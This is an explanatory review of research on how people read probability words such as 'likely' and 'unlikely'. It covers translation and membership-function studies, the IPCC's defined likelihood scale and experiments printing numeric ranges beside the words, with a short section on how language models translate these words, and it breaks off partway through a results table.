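# How people misread "likely": what probability words mean to different readers

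## Studies that ask people what number a word means

A probability word is a word or phrase that expresses how probable something is without a number, such as "likely", "unlikely" or "a small chance". A numeric credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number or range, such as 70% or 60 to 80%. Most everyday talk about the future relies on probability words, as does much of what doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts tell the people who depend on them. Since the 1960s, psychologists and statisticians have studied what happens when one person chooses such a word and another interprets it. Their basic method is the translation task, an experiment in which people state what number or range of numbers a probability word conveys to them.

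Sherman Kent, an American intelligence officer, ran a rough version of this task more or less by accident. In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates, which combined the work of the American intelligence agencies into forecasts for the government, concluded in a paper that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean far lower odds. Kent then put the same question to his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed to the wording. Each had somewhat different odds in mind, from about 20 to 80 at the lowest to 80 to 20 at the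 highest.

This is an anecdote that Kent wrote down more than a decade later, and the Board members named their odds only after the event. It is still useful evidence because the people who disagreed had worked on the sentence together. The Yugoslav paper was the twenty-ninth in its series, and Kent began to wonder whether the Board had spent five months agreeing on words but not on what they meant. He later drafted a defined scale, an official list that assigns each probability word a numeric range. His essay was also informed by David Wark, who had consulted him about a survey on the same problem. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, and much disagreement on other expressions.

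### Steady averages, scattered readers

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, even though the people, instructions and context varied. "Certain" averaged 95% and "impossible" 1%. Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "probable" averages 70%, "very probable" should average about 85%. They thought the averages were steady enough to serve as the basis of an official code.

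The form of the question does not seem to matter much either. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz (1989) asked people for the single best number for each of 18 expressions, the range of acceptable numbers, and the expressions that suited each multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%. The answers agreed closely across the three methods and indicated that phrases with "likely" are synonyms of phrases with "probable".

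Health research is much less reassuring. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 24 studies in which lay people gave numbers for probability words, mostly about side effects and disease risks. The average reading of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies, and that of "common" from 34% to 71%. Since these are averages of whole samples, individual answers must have varied at least as widely. Pooled over the studies, "rare" meant about 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% upper limit for the word in the European Commission's guideline on drug labels.

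Part of the contradiction comes from what the studies measure. An average can stay the same from group to group even when people within each group disagree. Suppose half the people in a group read "possible" as 5% and the other half read it as 50%. The average is 27.5%, and another group split the same way would produce the same average, though nobody in either group chose that number. Something close to this happens in practice. Mosteller and Youtz single out "possible" as the exception in their data because it has distinctly different meanings for different people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that respondents divide between readings near zero and readings near 50%, with a human average of about 37%.

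Kent had already described two usages of "possible" that would produce such a split. In one, the word covers everything between impossibility and certainty, and he wanted analysts to use it only that way. In the other, it means low odds, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20 percent. A reader who has the first usage in mind and must name a single number may well pick the middle of the scale.

### From a number to a curve

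Asking for one number also makes a reader with a vague idea report a precise one. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) replaced the number with a curve, called a membership function, which shows how well a word fits each probability from 0 to 1 for one person. A fit of 0 means the word does not describe that probability at all, and a fit of 1 means it describes it perfectly. The curve is not a probability distribution, so the area under it need not equal 1. A person may give a perfect fit to a whole range of probabilities.

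The experimenters obtained the curves without suggesting numbers to participants. They showed each probability as a spinner, a disc divided into two coloured sectors with an imaginary pointer that stops at random. On each trial a participant saw one word and two spinners, and judged which spinner the word described better and by how much. In a separate task the participant saw one spinner and two words. Curves built from the first set of judgments predicted the second set well.

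In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987), 20 graduate students compared six spinners in all 15 possible pairs for each phrase, moving an arrow along a line towards the better match. The response, R, runs from 1 (the left spinner fits far better) to 0 (the right one does), so 2R − 1 measures the left spinner's advantage on a scale from 1 to −1. A spinner's average advantage over all its comparisons gives its place on the phrase's curve, which is then rescaled to set the lowest permissible value at 0 and the best fit at 1. The students also rated directly how well the phrase described each spinner, one at a time. The two methods gave curves of nearly the same shape, but the direct ratings tended to be higher, which makes a phrase look vaguer, so the width of a curve depends somewhat on the method used to measure it.

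Two invented readers show what a curve adds. Asked for the best single number for "likely", Ana answers 0.65 and Ben 0.85. A translation task would record only the gap of 0.20. But suppose Ana's curve rises in a straight line from zero at 0.35 to its peak at 0.65 and falls back to zero at 0.95, while Ben's starts at 0.75, peaks at 0.85 and is back at zero by 0.95.

| Probability | How well "likely" fits, for Ana | How well "likely" fits, for Ben |
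| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

Ben misunderstands Ana more than she misunderstands him. When Ben says "likely" and means 0.85, Ana will guess too low, but she still counts 0.85 as a poor example of "likely". When Ana says it and means 0.65, Ben rules that value out altogether. If each of them accepts the word only where the fit is at least one half, Ana's "likely" covers 0.50 to 0.80 and Ben's covers 0.80 to 0.90, so they overlap only at 0.80.

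*A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) gives two summary measures for such curves. If μ(p) is the word's fit at probability p, the centre is W = ∫ p μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp, the average of all probabilities weighted by their fit. The spread is the matching variance, V = ∫ (p − W)² μ(p) dp / ∫ μ(p) dp. Ana's centre is 0.65 and Ben's is 0.85, and the square roots of their spreads are about 0.12 and 0.04. By that measure Ana's word is about three times as vague as Ben's, a difference that their two best numbers don't show.

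Real readers differ at least as much as these two. Of the 40 curves that Rapoport and colleagues drew for "probable" and "likely", 20 rose to a peak and then fell, while 17 kept rising, apart from small dips, up to 0.95, the highest probability in the study. People with a rising curve would count an event as likely however probable it was, while those whose curve peaked would expect a speaker who was nearly sure to use a stronger word.

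Wallsten and Budescu concede that predicting one spinner judgment from another is a weak test of whether the curves describe anything outside the laboratory task that produced them. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) ran a harder test in *Timed magnitude comparisons of numerical and nonnumerical expressions of uncertainty*. They showed people two expressions, such as "unlikely" and "thirty-five%", and timed how fast they picked the higher or the lower. People were slower when a word was involved. According to Wallsten and Budescu, a model that included the overlap between a person's curves predicted the response times 70% better than the same model without curves.

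### One person and many people

So far two things have been running together: how much people differ from one another, and how much one person's reading varies.

Individuals are fairly consistent in how they interpret a word. When Rapoport and colleagues retested their students a day or two later, each person's old and new curves correlated at 0.86 on average. A broad curve is therefore not a sign of carelessness, since a person can be consistently vague about a word, and many people are. Wallsten and Budescu report that when participants named the lowest and highest probability a word could stand for, the typical range was about 0.1 wide for "almost certain" and over 0.5 wide for "possible". In another experiment they describe, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 spinner probabilities. In about half of the cases, one person's use of a phrase varied more from trial to trial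 than it differed between people.

People agree fairly well on the order of probability words. Jaffe-Katz and colleagues had 20 native English speakers compare seven of these words in pairs. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was about 0.9 between one person's rankings in two sessions and about 0.8 between different people's rankings. Nearly everyone puts "likely" above "possible" and "possible" above "improbable", but people disagree about what probabilities those words mean. Most datasets contain only numerical estimates. To fill that gap, Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* used a public quiz that asked over 5,000 participants for comparisons as well as estimates.

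The same person also reads a probability word differently depending on the subject. One influence is the base rate, or how common the event is. People take "probable" to mean a higher chance of snow in the mountains of North Carolina in December than in October. Wallsten and Budescu consider an experiment with weather forecasters the strongest example of this. The US National Weather Service lets its staff use "chance" in rain forecasts only for 30 to 50%, so these readers had a fixed meaning for the word at work. They did not use that meaning consistently for medical questions, where they read a "chance" that a twisted ankle was sprained as 39% on average and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot as 18%.

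How bad the event would be also seems to affect readings, though the evidence is thinner. Weber and Hilton, whose 1990 experiments Wallsten and Budescu summarise, found that people read the same phrase as a higher probability when the medical outcome was more severe. Severe illnesses are also rarer than mild ones, so severity raises a reading while the base rate lowers it, and the two effects are hard to separate. In the flu-shot figure, the base rate had the stronger effect. A 1991 study of cancer patients found no effect of severity. The patients responded to a phrase in much the same way whether it concerned illness or death. Good news may raise a reading too. French readers gave higher numbers to the same 24 expressions when the prediction was that a child would pass a test rather than fail it.

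Wallsten and Budescu cite two studies, one with political forecasters and one with students, in which people's numbers for most expressions differed more when the word appeared in a specific context than when it stood alone. The most likely reason is that readers bring their own beliefs about the event to the word. Two people who disagree about how often flu shots go wrong will disagree about what "a chance" of it means, even if their curves for "chance" were identical when the word described a spinner.

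In two experiments with very different methods, people who received a forecast in words assigned it probabilities closer to 0.5 than the forecaster had intended. This regressive reading makes a confident forecast sound less confident than it was.

### Where the meaning gets lost

Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) tested whether people judge worse when they think in probability words than in numbers. Each judge chose a limited vocabulary of probability words and scaled every word in it, so that the experimenters could interpret "fairly likely" by that judge's own standard rather than another reader's. The judges assessed whether statements about geography, history and demography were true, using words in one session and numbers in another. A scoring rule measured how close their stated confidence came to the truth, and the scores were virtually identical for words and numbers.

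So probability words can convey nearly everything a judge knows, provided that whoever interprets them knows what that judge means by each one. This suggests that misunderstanding arises mainly when the words pass between people, because a reader who doesn't know the judge's meanings uses her own. However, the judges were more overconfident when they used words, and they chose the middle of the scale more often when they used numbers. In ordinary life, people also don't work out where each word falls on a numerical scale before they speak.

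When a speaker and a listener attach different meanings to "likely", neither notices, because each finds the sentence clear and nothing in the conversation exposes the difference. Budescu and Wallsten called this the "illusion of communication" in 1985. Kent's Board could have gone on for years without noticing that its members meant different things, had an outsider not asked about the odds. People typically underestimate how widely others' readings vary, as did the medical doctors whom Brun and Teigen questioned in 1988.

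Some evidence suggests that people are partly aware that probability words mean different things to different people. In a survey of more than 400 people that Jaffe-Katz and colleagues cite, 65% preferred to express uncertainty to others in words, yet 70% preferred to receive it from others as numbers. About a third held both preferences. Wallsten and Budescu suppose that these people realise how differently others choose their phrases. If so, they do not apply that thought to their own choice of phrases.

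### The same task for language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use and interpret probability words, and researchers have begun asking them to translate these words into numbers. Two papers from 2026 seem to report conflicting results.

Petridis and colleagues gave 11 expressions to 19 models, ranging from the small Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked for a single number from 0 to 100, ten times per word, and compared the results with the human averages of Mosteller and Youtz. As a group, the models gave numbers close to the human averages and ranked the words in the same order. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models also gave most words somewhat higher numbers than people do, perhaps more so for negative words such as "unlikely". As a result, their numbers for opposites come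 closer to adding up to 100. "Likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people.

In another test, the researchers gave each model a number and asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query for a number to match that word. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the first on average. Four of the smaller models missed by more than 25 points on average, while a model that answered 50 every time would miss by 25.

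Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, report that "very likely" has a value of 0.853 for people and 0.355 for GPT-4o, and that "almost certain" has values of 0.92 and 0.677. The human values come from ordinary tasks in which people translate phrases into numbers. To get the GPT-4o values, the researchers prompted the model to answer questions and include probability words in its reasoning, then searched for the value of each word that best predicted a correct answer, rather than asking the model what the words meant. The study therefore compares what people say a phrase means with how often GPT-4o is right when it uses the phrase.

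Some of the fitted values also seem unreliable. "Likely" gets exactly 0, far below "can", and several unrelated phrases share the same figure to three decimals. These values seem to reflect the fitting method, or too few examples, more than what GPT-4o conveys by "likely". Duan and colleagues warn that values for rarely used phrases are unstable, and they add a term to the fit that pulls similar phrases together. Their broader finding does not depend on single words. When they interpreted the models' phrases using the human values, the phrases helped to tell right answers from wrong ones in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On a set of school mathematics problems, however, GPT-4o's phrases did worse than guessing.

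The two results are compatible because a model can translate "very likely" into a number much as people do and still attach the phrase to answers that are often wrong. Petridis and colleagues tested vocabulary, while Duan and colleagues tested something closer to the overconfidence that Wallsten and colleagues measured in their human judges. Petridis and colleagues also presented the words in isolation, without the context that changes how people read them. Context affects models too. Earlier work by Belem and colleagues found that models give the same expression a higher number when it accompanies a statement they treat as true, and that this shift is larger than in people. Even a model close to the human average can be misread by a particular reader, since Ana and Ben can both be far from that average.

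## How readers took the IPCC's defined terms

A defined scale is meant to make writer and reader attach the same numbers to a word. One of the best-studied is the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave each of seven terms a range of probabilities.

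| Term | Probability of the outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

The ranges nest inside one another. An event with a probability of 99.5% is virtually certain, very likely and likely, because 99.5% lies within all three ranges. Likewise, an event with a probability of 0.5% is exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely and unlikely. The note also permits a few extra terms, including "extremely likely" (95 to 100%) and "more likely than not" (above 50%), so five terms apply to the 99.5% event.

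The IPCC's table defines "likely" as 66 to 100%, but many people expect a writer who is nearly sure to choose a stronger word, as did the students whose curves for "likely" peaked and then fell. They would often be right about the IPCC too, because Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to choose the most informative wording. An author who does so will write "very likely" for 95% and keep "likely" for roughly 66 to 90%.

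The seven terms are also meant as a fallback. When authors know enough, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a full probability distribution, or a range such as 90 to 95%, without any of the terms.

The scale seems to be unchanged in the current assessment cycle, which began in 2023. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops held in February 2026, still cites the 2010 note as the guidance on uncertainty. Members of the workshops' steering committee wrote the briefing, and the IPCC has not endorsed it. New guidance could still arrive before the cycle's main reports, which have no agreed publication dates. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported on 4 December that governments had again put off setting them.

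### An experiment with the 2007 report

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested the scale on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each volunteer read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, which used the same limits for the terms as the table above. "Very likely", "likely", "unlikely" and "very unlikely" appeared in three sentences each, and "more likely than not" in one. For each sentence, the volunteers moved a cursor along a line to show the probability they thought the report's authors intended, and the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant.

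The study had four groups. A control group of 65 saw the sentences alone, like readers who don't know that the IPCC defines its terms. A second group of 67 saw the IPCC's table and could return to it at any time by clicking a button. The other 91 volunteers formed two groups that read the sentences in dual format, with the numeric range beside each probability word. One group saw the IPCC's own wide ranges, and the other saw narrower ranges inside those limits, 5 points wide for the two "very" terms and 10 points wide for the others.

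Readers took all four main terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. The table below pools the two groups that had no numbers in the text and the two that did.

| Term | Median best estimate, no range in text | Median best estimate, range in text | Estimates outside the IPCC's range, no range in text | Estimates outside the IPCC's range, range in text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
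| Very likely | 86% | 90% | 67% | 53% |
| Likely | 67% | 70% | 46% | 37% |
| Unlikely | 33% | 24% | 49% | 36% |
| Very unlikely | 33% | 17% | 73% | 60% |

A quarter of the subjects put "very likely" below 70%. In one of the sentences with that term, the IPCC said that average Northern Hemisphere temperatures were very likely higher in the second half of the 20th century than in any other 50-year period of the last 500 years. Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that the IPCC's writers had so low a figure in mind.

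Having the table made only a small difference. Excluding "more likely than not", 13.5% of the ranges people gave with the table were entirely within the IPCC's limits, compared with 6.1% in the control group. People also confused the order of the terms about as often with the table as without it. Printing the ranges in the text worked better. Overall, inconsistent best estimates fell from 53% to 41%, and the share of people who put at least one pair of terms in the wrong order fell from 64% to 50%.

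Readers saw less uncertainty in a word with the narrow ranges than with the wide ones. A typical reader's lowest and highest values for "very likely" were 11 points apart with the narrow ranges and 23 with the wide ones. The narrow ranges did not make best estimates noticeably more accurate.

Still, 41% is a high error rate when the range is printed beside the word. The median estimate for "very unlikely" was 17%, although the range shown went no higher than 10%. Readers' own definitions of the term can hardly explain that. Perhaps some readers answered with their own beliefs about the climate, or lost track of what the sentence claimed.

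### Double negatives and strict scoring

The sentences were hard to follow. To get three for each term, Budescu and colleagues reworded four findings by replacing "likely" with "unlikely", or "very likely" with "very unlikely", and reversing the claim. This turned three of the four into double negatives, such as the statement that it is very unlikely that heat waves and other extremes "will not continue to become more frequent".

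A reader who misses one of those negatives will give the chance that heat waves do become more frequent, perhaps 90%, when the correct answer is at most 10%. Budescu and colleagues averaged each person's answers across the sentences that shared a term, so one such mistake can distort that person's result for the term. Answers of 90%, 10% and 10% average 37%, which looks just like a regressive reading of "very unlikely".

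The data only partly fit this suspicion. Without printed ranges, the median for "very unlikely" was 23 points above its limit, while the median for "very likely" was only 4 points below its limit. Confusing sentences would cause that kind of imbalance. But readers did hardly worse on "unlikely" than on "likely", even though all three "unlikely" sentences were reworded. Two of the three "very unlikely" sentences had no double negative, and Budescu and colleagues report no systematic differences between sentences with the same term. The results for "likely" and "very likely" are safer evidence because those sentences kept the IPCC's wording, and readers' estimates for them were also pulled toward 50%.

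The scoring was also strict. A person's range counted as consistent only if both ends lay inside the IPCC's limits. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60 to 90%, with a best estimate of 75%, had understood the word quite well but did not pass. Mastrandrea and colleagues later described the limits as "fuzzy", so a lower end of 60% is barely an error. The best estimates are a fairer test, but they too were scored only as right or wrong, so 89% for "very likely" counted the same as 40%.

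"Very likely" runs up to 100%, so wrong answers can only be too low, and wrong answers for "very unlikely" can only be too high. Even careless errors would therefore look regressive. Assignment to groups was also not fully random. The first 79 subjects could only enter the control group or the table group, so any difference between early and late volunteers could have affected the comparison with the dual format.

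These faults make the exact error rates doubtful, but strict scoring can't explain why a quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. The readers' politics don't seem to explain it either, at least in this sample. Budescu and colleagues found no consistent link between people's readings and their age, sex or attitudes to climate change. A multinational study in 2014 found regressive readings outside Illinois too.

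### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors rate their "confidence" in a finding separately from its likelihood. Confidence has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far the sources agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that confidence is not a probability.

Two coins show the difference between likelihood and confidence. We can be very confident that a coin that landed heads in half of ten thousand tosses has a 50% chance of landing heads. A bent coin that nobody has tossed may also get 50%, for want of a better number, but with low confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" for cases like the bent coin, because the term should not express a lack of knowledge.

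The distinction is hard to keep in mind, partly because the IPCC used to draw it differently. The 2007 report defined confidence levels with numbers, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The 2010 note kept these terms but no longer gave them numbers.

In its 2013 report, the IPCC used both scales for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. It judged that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence). The last judgement is hard to interpret because "very unlikely" already means a chance of at most 10%. "Medium confidence" could mean that the true chance might exceed 10%, or only that the evidence behind the 10% is not very good.

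The guidance note is unclear about whether a likelihood can come with less than high confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues expect authors in most cases to state either a confidence level or a likelihood. When authors assign a likelihood, their confidence "should be" high or very high, and by that rule the judgement about 6°C should not have appeared in this form. But under the same note, authors may omit the confidence level only when it is high or very high, which implies that a likelihood can come with a lower one.

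In 2017 the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed that when a likelihood is given with a confidence level, the confidence should apply to a range of probabilities. The same evidence can support a narrow range with medium confidence and a wider range with high confidence. If the chance of more than 6°C is at most 10% with medium confidence, then someone who wants high confidence must allow for a larger chance, say up to 20%. How much confidence to demand depends on what is at stake. A city planning a flood barrier for the next century would use the wider range, while someone making a cheap and reversible choice could use the narrow one.

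Others treat confidence as resilience, meaning how little new evidence would change a probability. On this interpretation, the city should use 10% now, however high the stakes, but it has a reason to delay expensive commitments or pay for more research because the figure may soon change. The two interpretations can therefore lead the city to build different barriers after reading the same sentence.

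IPCC authors also disagree about how confidence relates to likelihood. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines. The respondents gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than when it came with "high confidence". The official range is the same in both cases, so these experts were letting confidence change the meaning of the likelihood term. Bradley and his colleagues recommend something similar, but the guidance note does not. Physical scientists knew the note better than the others and followed it more often.

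In *Confident, likely, or both*, Janzwood (2020) studied three special reports that the IPCC published after its 2013–14 assessment, and interviewed some of their authors. Confusion about how the confidence and likelihood scales differ had persisted, even though authors were increasingly using confidence terms. One recent response, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026), proposes an updated framework for confidence statements, but only for research on whether climate policies work.

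A reader's understanding of "likely" alone can be checked against the IPCC's table, but it is not clear how "very unlikely (medium confidence)" should be read.

### What "unlikely" suggests besides a number

Readers can also get the number right but take an unintended message from the word. Phrases differ in directionality, meaning whether they draw attention to the event happening or not happening. "A small chance of flooding" makes people think about how a flood might happen, while "flooding is unlikely" makes them think about why it won't. All the IPCC scale's terms for low probabilities draw attention to the event not happening.

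Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In one of them, 481 British residents read either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they took "unlikely" to mean 24% and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. They then chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. Of those who read "unlikely", 97% chose the reason against a flood, that the area was far from the river, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility".

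Participants also imagined a televised discussion in which one climate scientist says either that a temperature rise of 3°C is "unlikely" or that there is "a small possibility" of it. Of those given "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the others and 22% thought the scientist agreed. For "a small possibility", the figures were almost exactly reversed. "Unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility", so the difference cannot be due to people taking "unlikely" to mean a lower probability.

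In another task, participants saw a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, and picked an amount to complete the sentence. Sixty per cent of the "unlikely" group picked an amount that no model had projected, compared with 11% of the other group. People who answered every comprehension question correctly did this just as often, so misreading the graph doesn't explain it. The choice is also consistent with the IPCC's definition, since the range for "unlikely" starts at zero. But planners need to hear about outcomes with a 20% chance, and "unlikely" is a poor way to tell them because it makes people think of impossible outcomes. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier computer game in which players were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability".

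One way to avoid the problem is to call the opposite outcome "likely", and IPCC authors seem to prefer this. Juanchich and colleagues counted 26 uses of "likely" for every "unlikely" in the sixth assessment report. To test whether this helps, they gave each of 802 people one of four projections about warming of 3°C, all attributed to the IPCC. One projection used only numbers.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 who would agree (average guess) | Readers who focused on the event happening |
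| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| Small probability of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% |
| 10–33% probability of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% |
| Likely not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% |

The numeric wording had much the same effect as "a small probability" and did not suggest the disagreement that "unlikely" did. "Likely not" did no better than "unlikely". No wording made people more worried about the projection than the other three did, although in a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

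The results for perceived agreement may partly reflect what people already believed about warming, rather than grammar alone. Someone who expects severe warming, and believes that scientists do too, will hear "unlikely to reach 3°C" as a claim that many scientists would reject. The same person could accept "a small probability of reaching 3°C" as a warning. The low score for "likely not" fits this explanation, since that phrase also plays down the warming. The later experiment fits it too. The wording of temperature forecasts changed perceived agreement when the projected warming was lower than people expected, but not significantly when it was higher. For changes in winter rainfall, which people knew less about, the wording affected concern but had no clear effect on perceived agreement.

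The comparison with numbers is also slightly uneven. "Unlikely" officially covers 0 to 33%, but the numeric version started at 10%, which excluded chances close to zero. No group in that experiment read "unlikely" with its range printed beside it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the number would cancel the word's suggestion of disagreement or the word would affect how readers understood the number.

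## Experiments comparing words, numbers and both

A defined scale can fail because readers never look it up, or because they can't set aside what a word already means to them. Psychologists have tested three remedies: printing the range beside the word every time (the dual format), redrawing the ranges to fit how people ordinarily use the words, and printing only numbers.

### The range beside the word

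After the 2009 experiment in Illinois, Budescu and his colleagues tested the dual format on larger and more varied samples. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of a national survey of Americans that Budescu's group published in 2012. On average, 21% of a person's best estimates fell within the IPCC's ranges with words alone, 19% with access to the table and 30% with the dual format. Unlike in the Illinois experiment, people's readings varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change, but the dual format helped whatever their views.

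The group's largest test, published in 2014, had 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and nearly 11,000 valid responses. Everyone read eight sentences from IPCC reports, two for each of four terms. Half the test used the IPCC's usual practice, with the table a click away, and the other half used the dual format. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), a paper for an IPCC meeting on communication, gives the share of estimates that agreed with the IPCC's definitions.

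| Term | Table available | Range beside the word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Agreement roughly doubled for the two "very" terms, but for every term more than half of the estimates fell outside the range given in the sentence. The table did badly partly because people ignored it; Wintle and colleagues report that people clicked on the link only about one time in eight. The dual format also made interpretations more similar across languages, which is useful to a body that writes for governments worldwide.

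Some of the remaining error may come from how the ranges were written. The 2014 study used "greater than 90%" rather than "90 to 100%", and Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Harris and others in which readers' estimates were pulled less toward 50% when both limits appeared.

Wintle and colleagues ran their own test with 924 people, over half of them Australian, using sentences from American intelligence reports. The American intelligence scale has ranges that don't overlap. "Very unlikely" is 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%. Each person saw one of four layouts and gave a lowest, highest and best number for each sentence.

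The main measure was the overlap between the reader's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of both. If the official range is 5 to 20% and a reader answers 1 to 15%, the ranges share 10 percentage points out of a total span of 19, so the overlap is 53%.

| Layout | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
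| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people who had the link or the pop-up ever used it. Among those who did, the overlap was higher, at 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-up, but still well below 66%. Even people who used the table opened it for only two of the eight sentences on average, so this comparison still partly measures whether people looked.

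People who saw only words agreed with the American scale 59% of the time. In the 2014 study, people who could also see the numbers agreed with the IPCC's scale 40% of the time on average. The comparison is rough because the samples and sentences were different. Still, reading "very likely" as 85% fits the American scale but not the IPCC's, which suggests that the choice of ranges matters a good deal.

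### Ranges that fit ordinary usage

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues worked out where the boundaries would lie if readers set them. They used answers from about 340 Americans in the 2014 study, who had given a lowest, highest and best number for each term outside any sentence.

They drew the boundaries in two ways. In the first, they counted how many people chose each number as the best for "unlikely" and for "very unlikely", and put the boundary where the two curves cross. Above that point, more people would call the probability "unlikely" than "very unlikely". In the second, they used the three numbers to build a membership function for each person, averaged these curves for each term, and again put the boundary where neighbouring curves cross.

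| Term | IPCC | From best numbers | From averaged curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% | 65 to 100% | 75 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% | 45 to 65% | 40 to 75% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% | 15 to 45% | 15 to 40% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% | 0 to 15% | 0 to 15% |

Ho and colleagues then checked these ranges against British and Australian readers' answers to the eight IPCC sentences. Budescu puts agreement at around 40%, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges. The 2015 paper reports slightly better results, from 41 to 50% depending on the country and the method. The IPCC's four ranges add up to 87 percentage points and each new set adds up to 100, so most of the improvement probably comes from giving the extra room to "very likely", where readers need it, rather than simply from making every range wider.

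However, nobody in this test read a report that used the new ranges. Ho and colleagues rescored answers that people had given with the IPCC's table available. The result shows that the new ranges describe ordinary usage better, but not that they would make a report clearer. Even with boundaries chosen to fit, half or more of the estimates fell outside the ranges, and moving a boundary can't make two readers like Ana and Ben agree on what a word means.

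The new ranges also create problems for writers. Under the averaged curves, a writer who gives an event a 45% chance should call it "likely", although it has a 55% chance of not happening. This is partly because the scale has only four terms and none is meant for the middle, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the number of terms. A harder problem is that "very likely" now covers everything from 75% up, so a scientist who is 95% sure needs another way to say so.

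In a second study, Ho and colleagues derived ranges for probability words from 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them on 27 British analysts. The British analysts' readings agreed with the ranges based on averaged curves 79% of the time, with the American scale 53% of the time and with Britain's own scale 56% of the time. For most individual terms, their readings were closer to the American scale than to the British one.

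### Numbers without words

An experiment needs a group that sees only numbers to test whether the words in the dual format have any effect. Mandel and Irwin (2021) included such a group in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. Their 1,202 American and Canadian adult participants read about a group of 1,000 civilians displaced in a humanitarian crisis. In one version, an intelligence analyst forecast that half of the civilians would survive, and in another, that half would die.

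One group read that this was "likely" or "unlikely", another read the word with its numerical range, and a third read only the range. All three groups had first seen NATO's scale, which defines "unlikely" as 10 to 40% and "likely" as 60 to 90%, and could look at it again before answering. They then used three sliders to give their best, lowest and highest estimates of the analyst's probability.

| What the forecast contained | Best estimates inside NATO's range | Answers of 49 to 51% |
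| --- | --- | --- |
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
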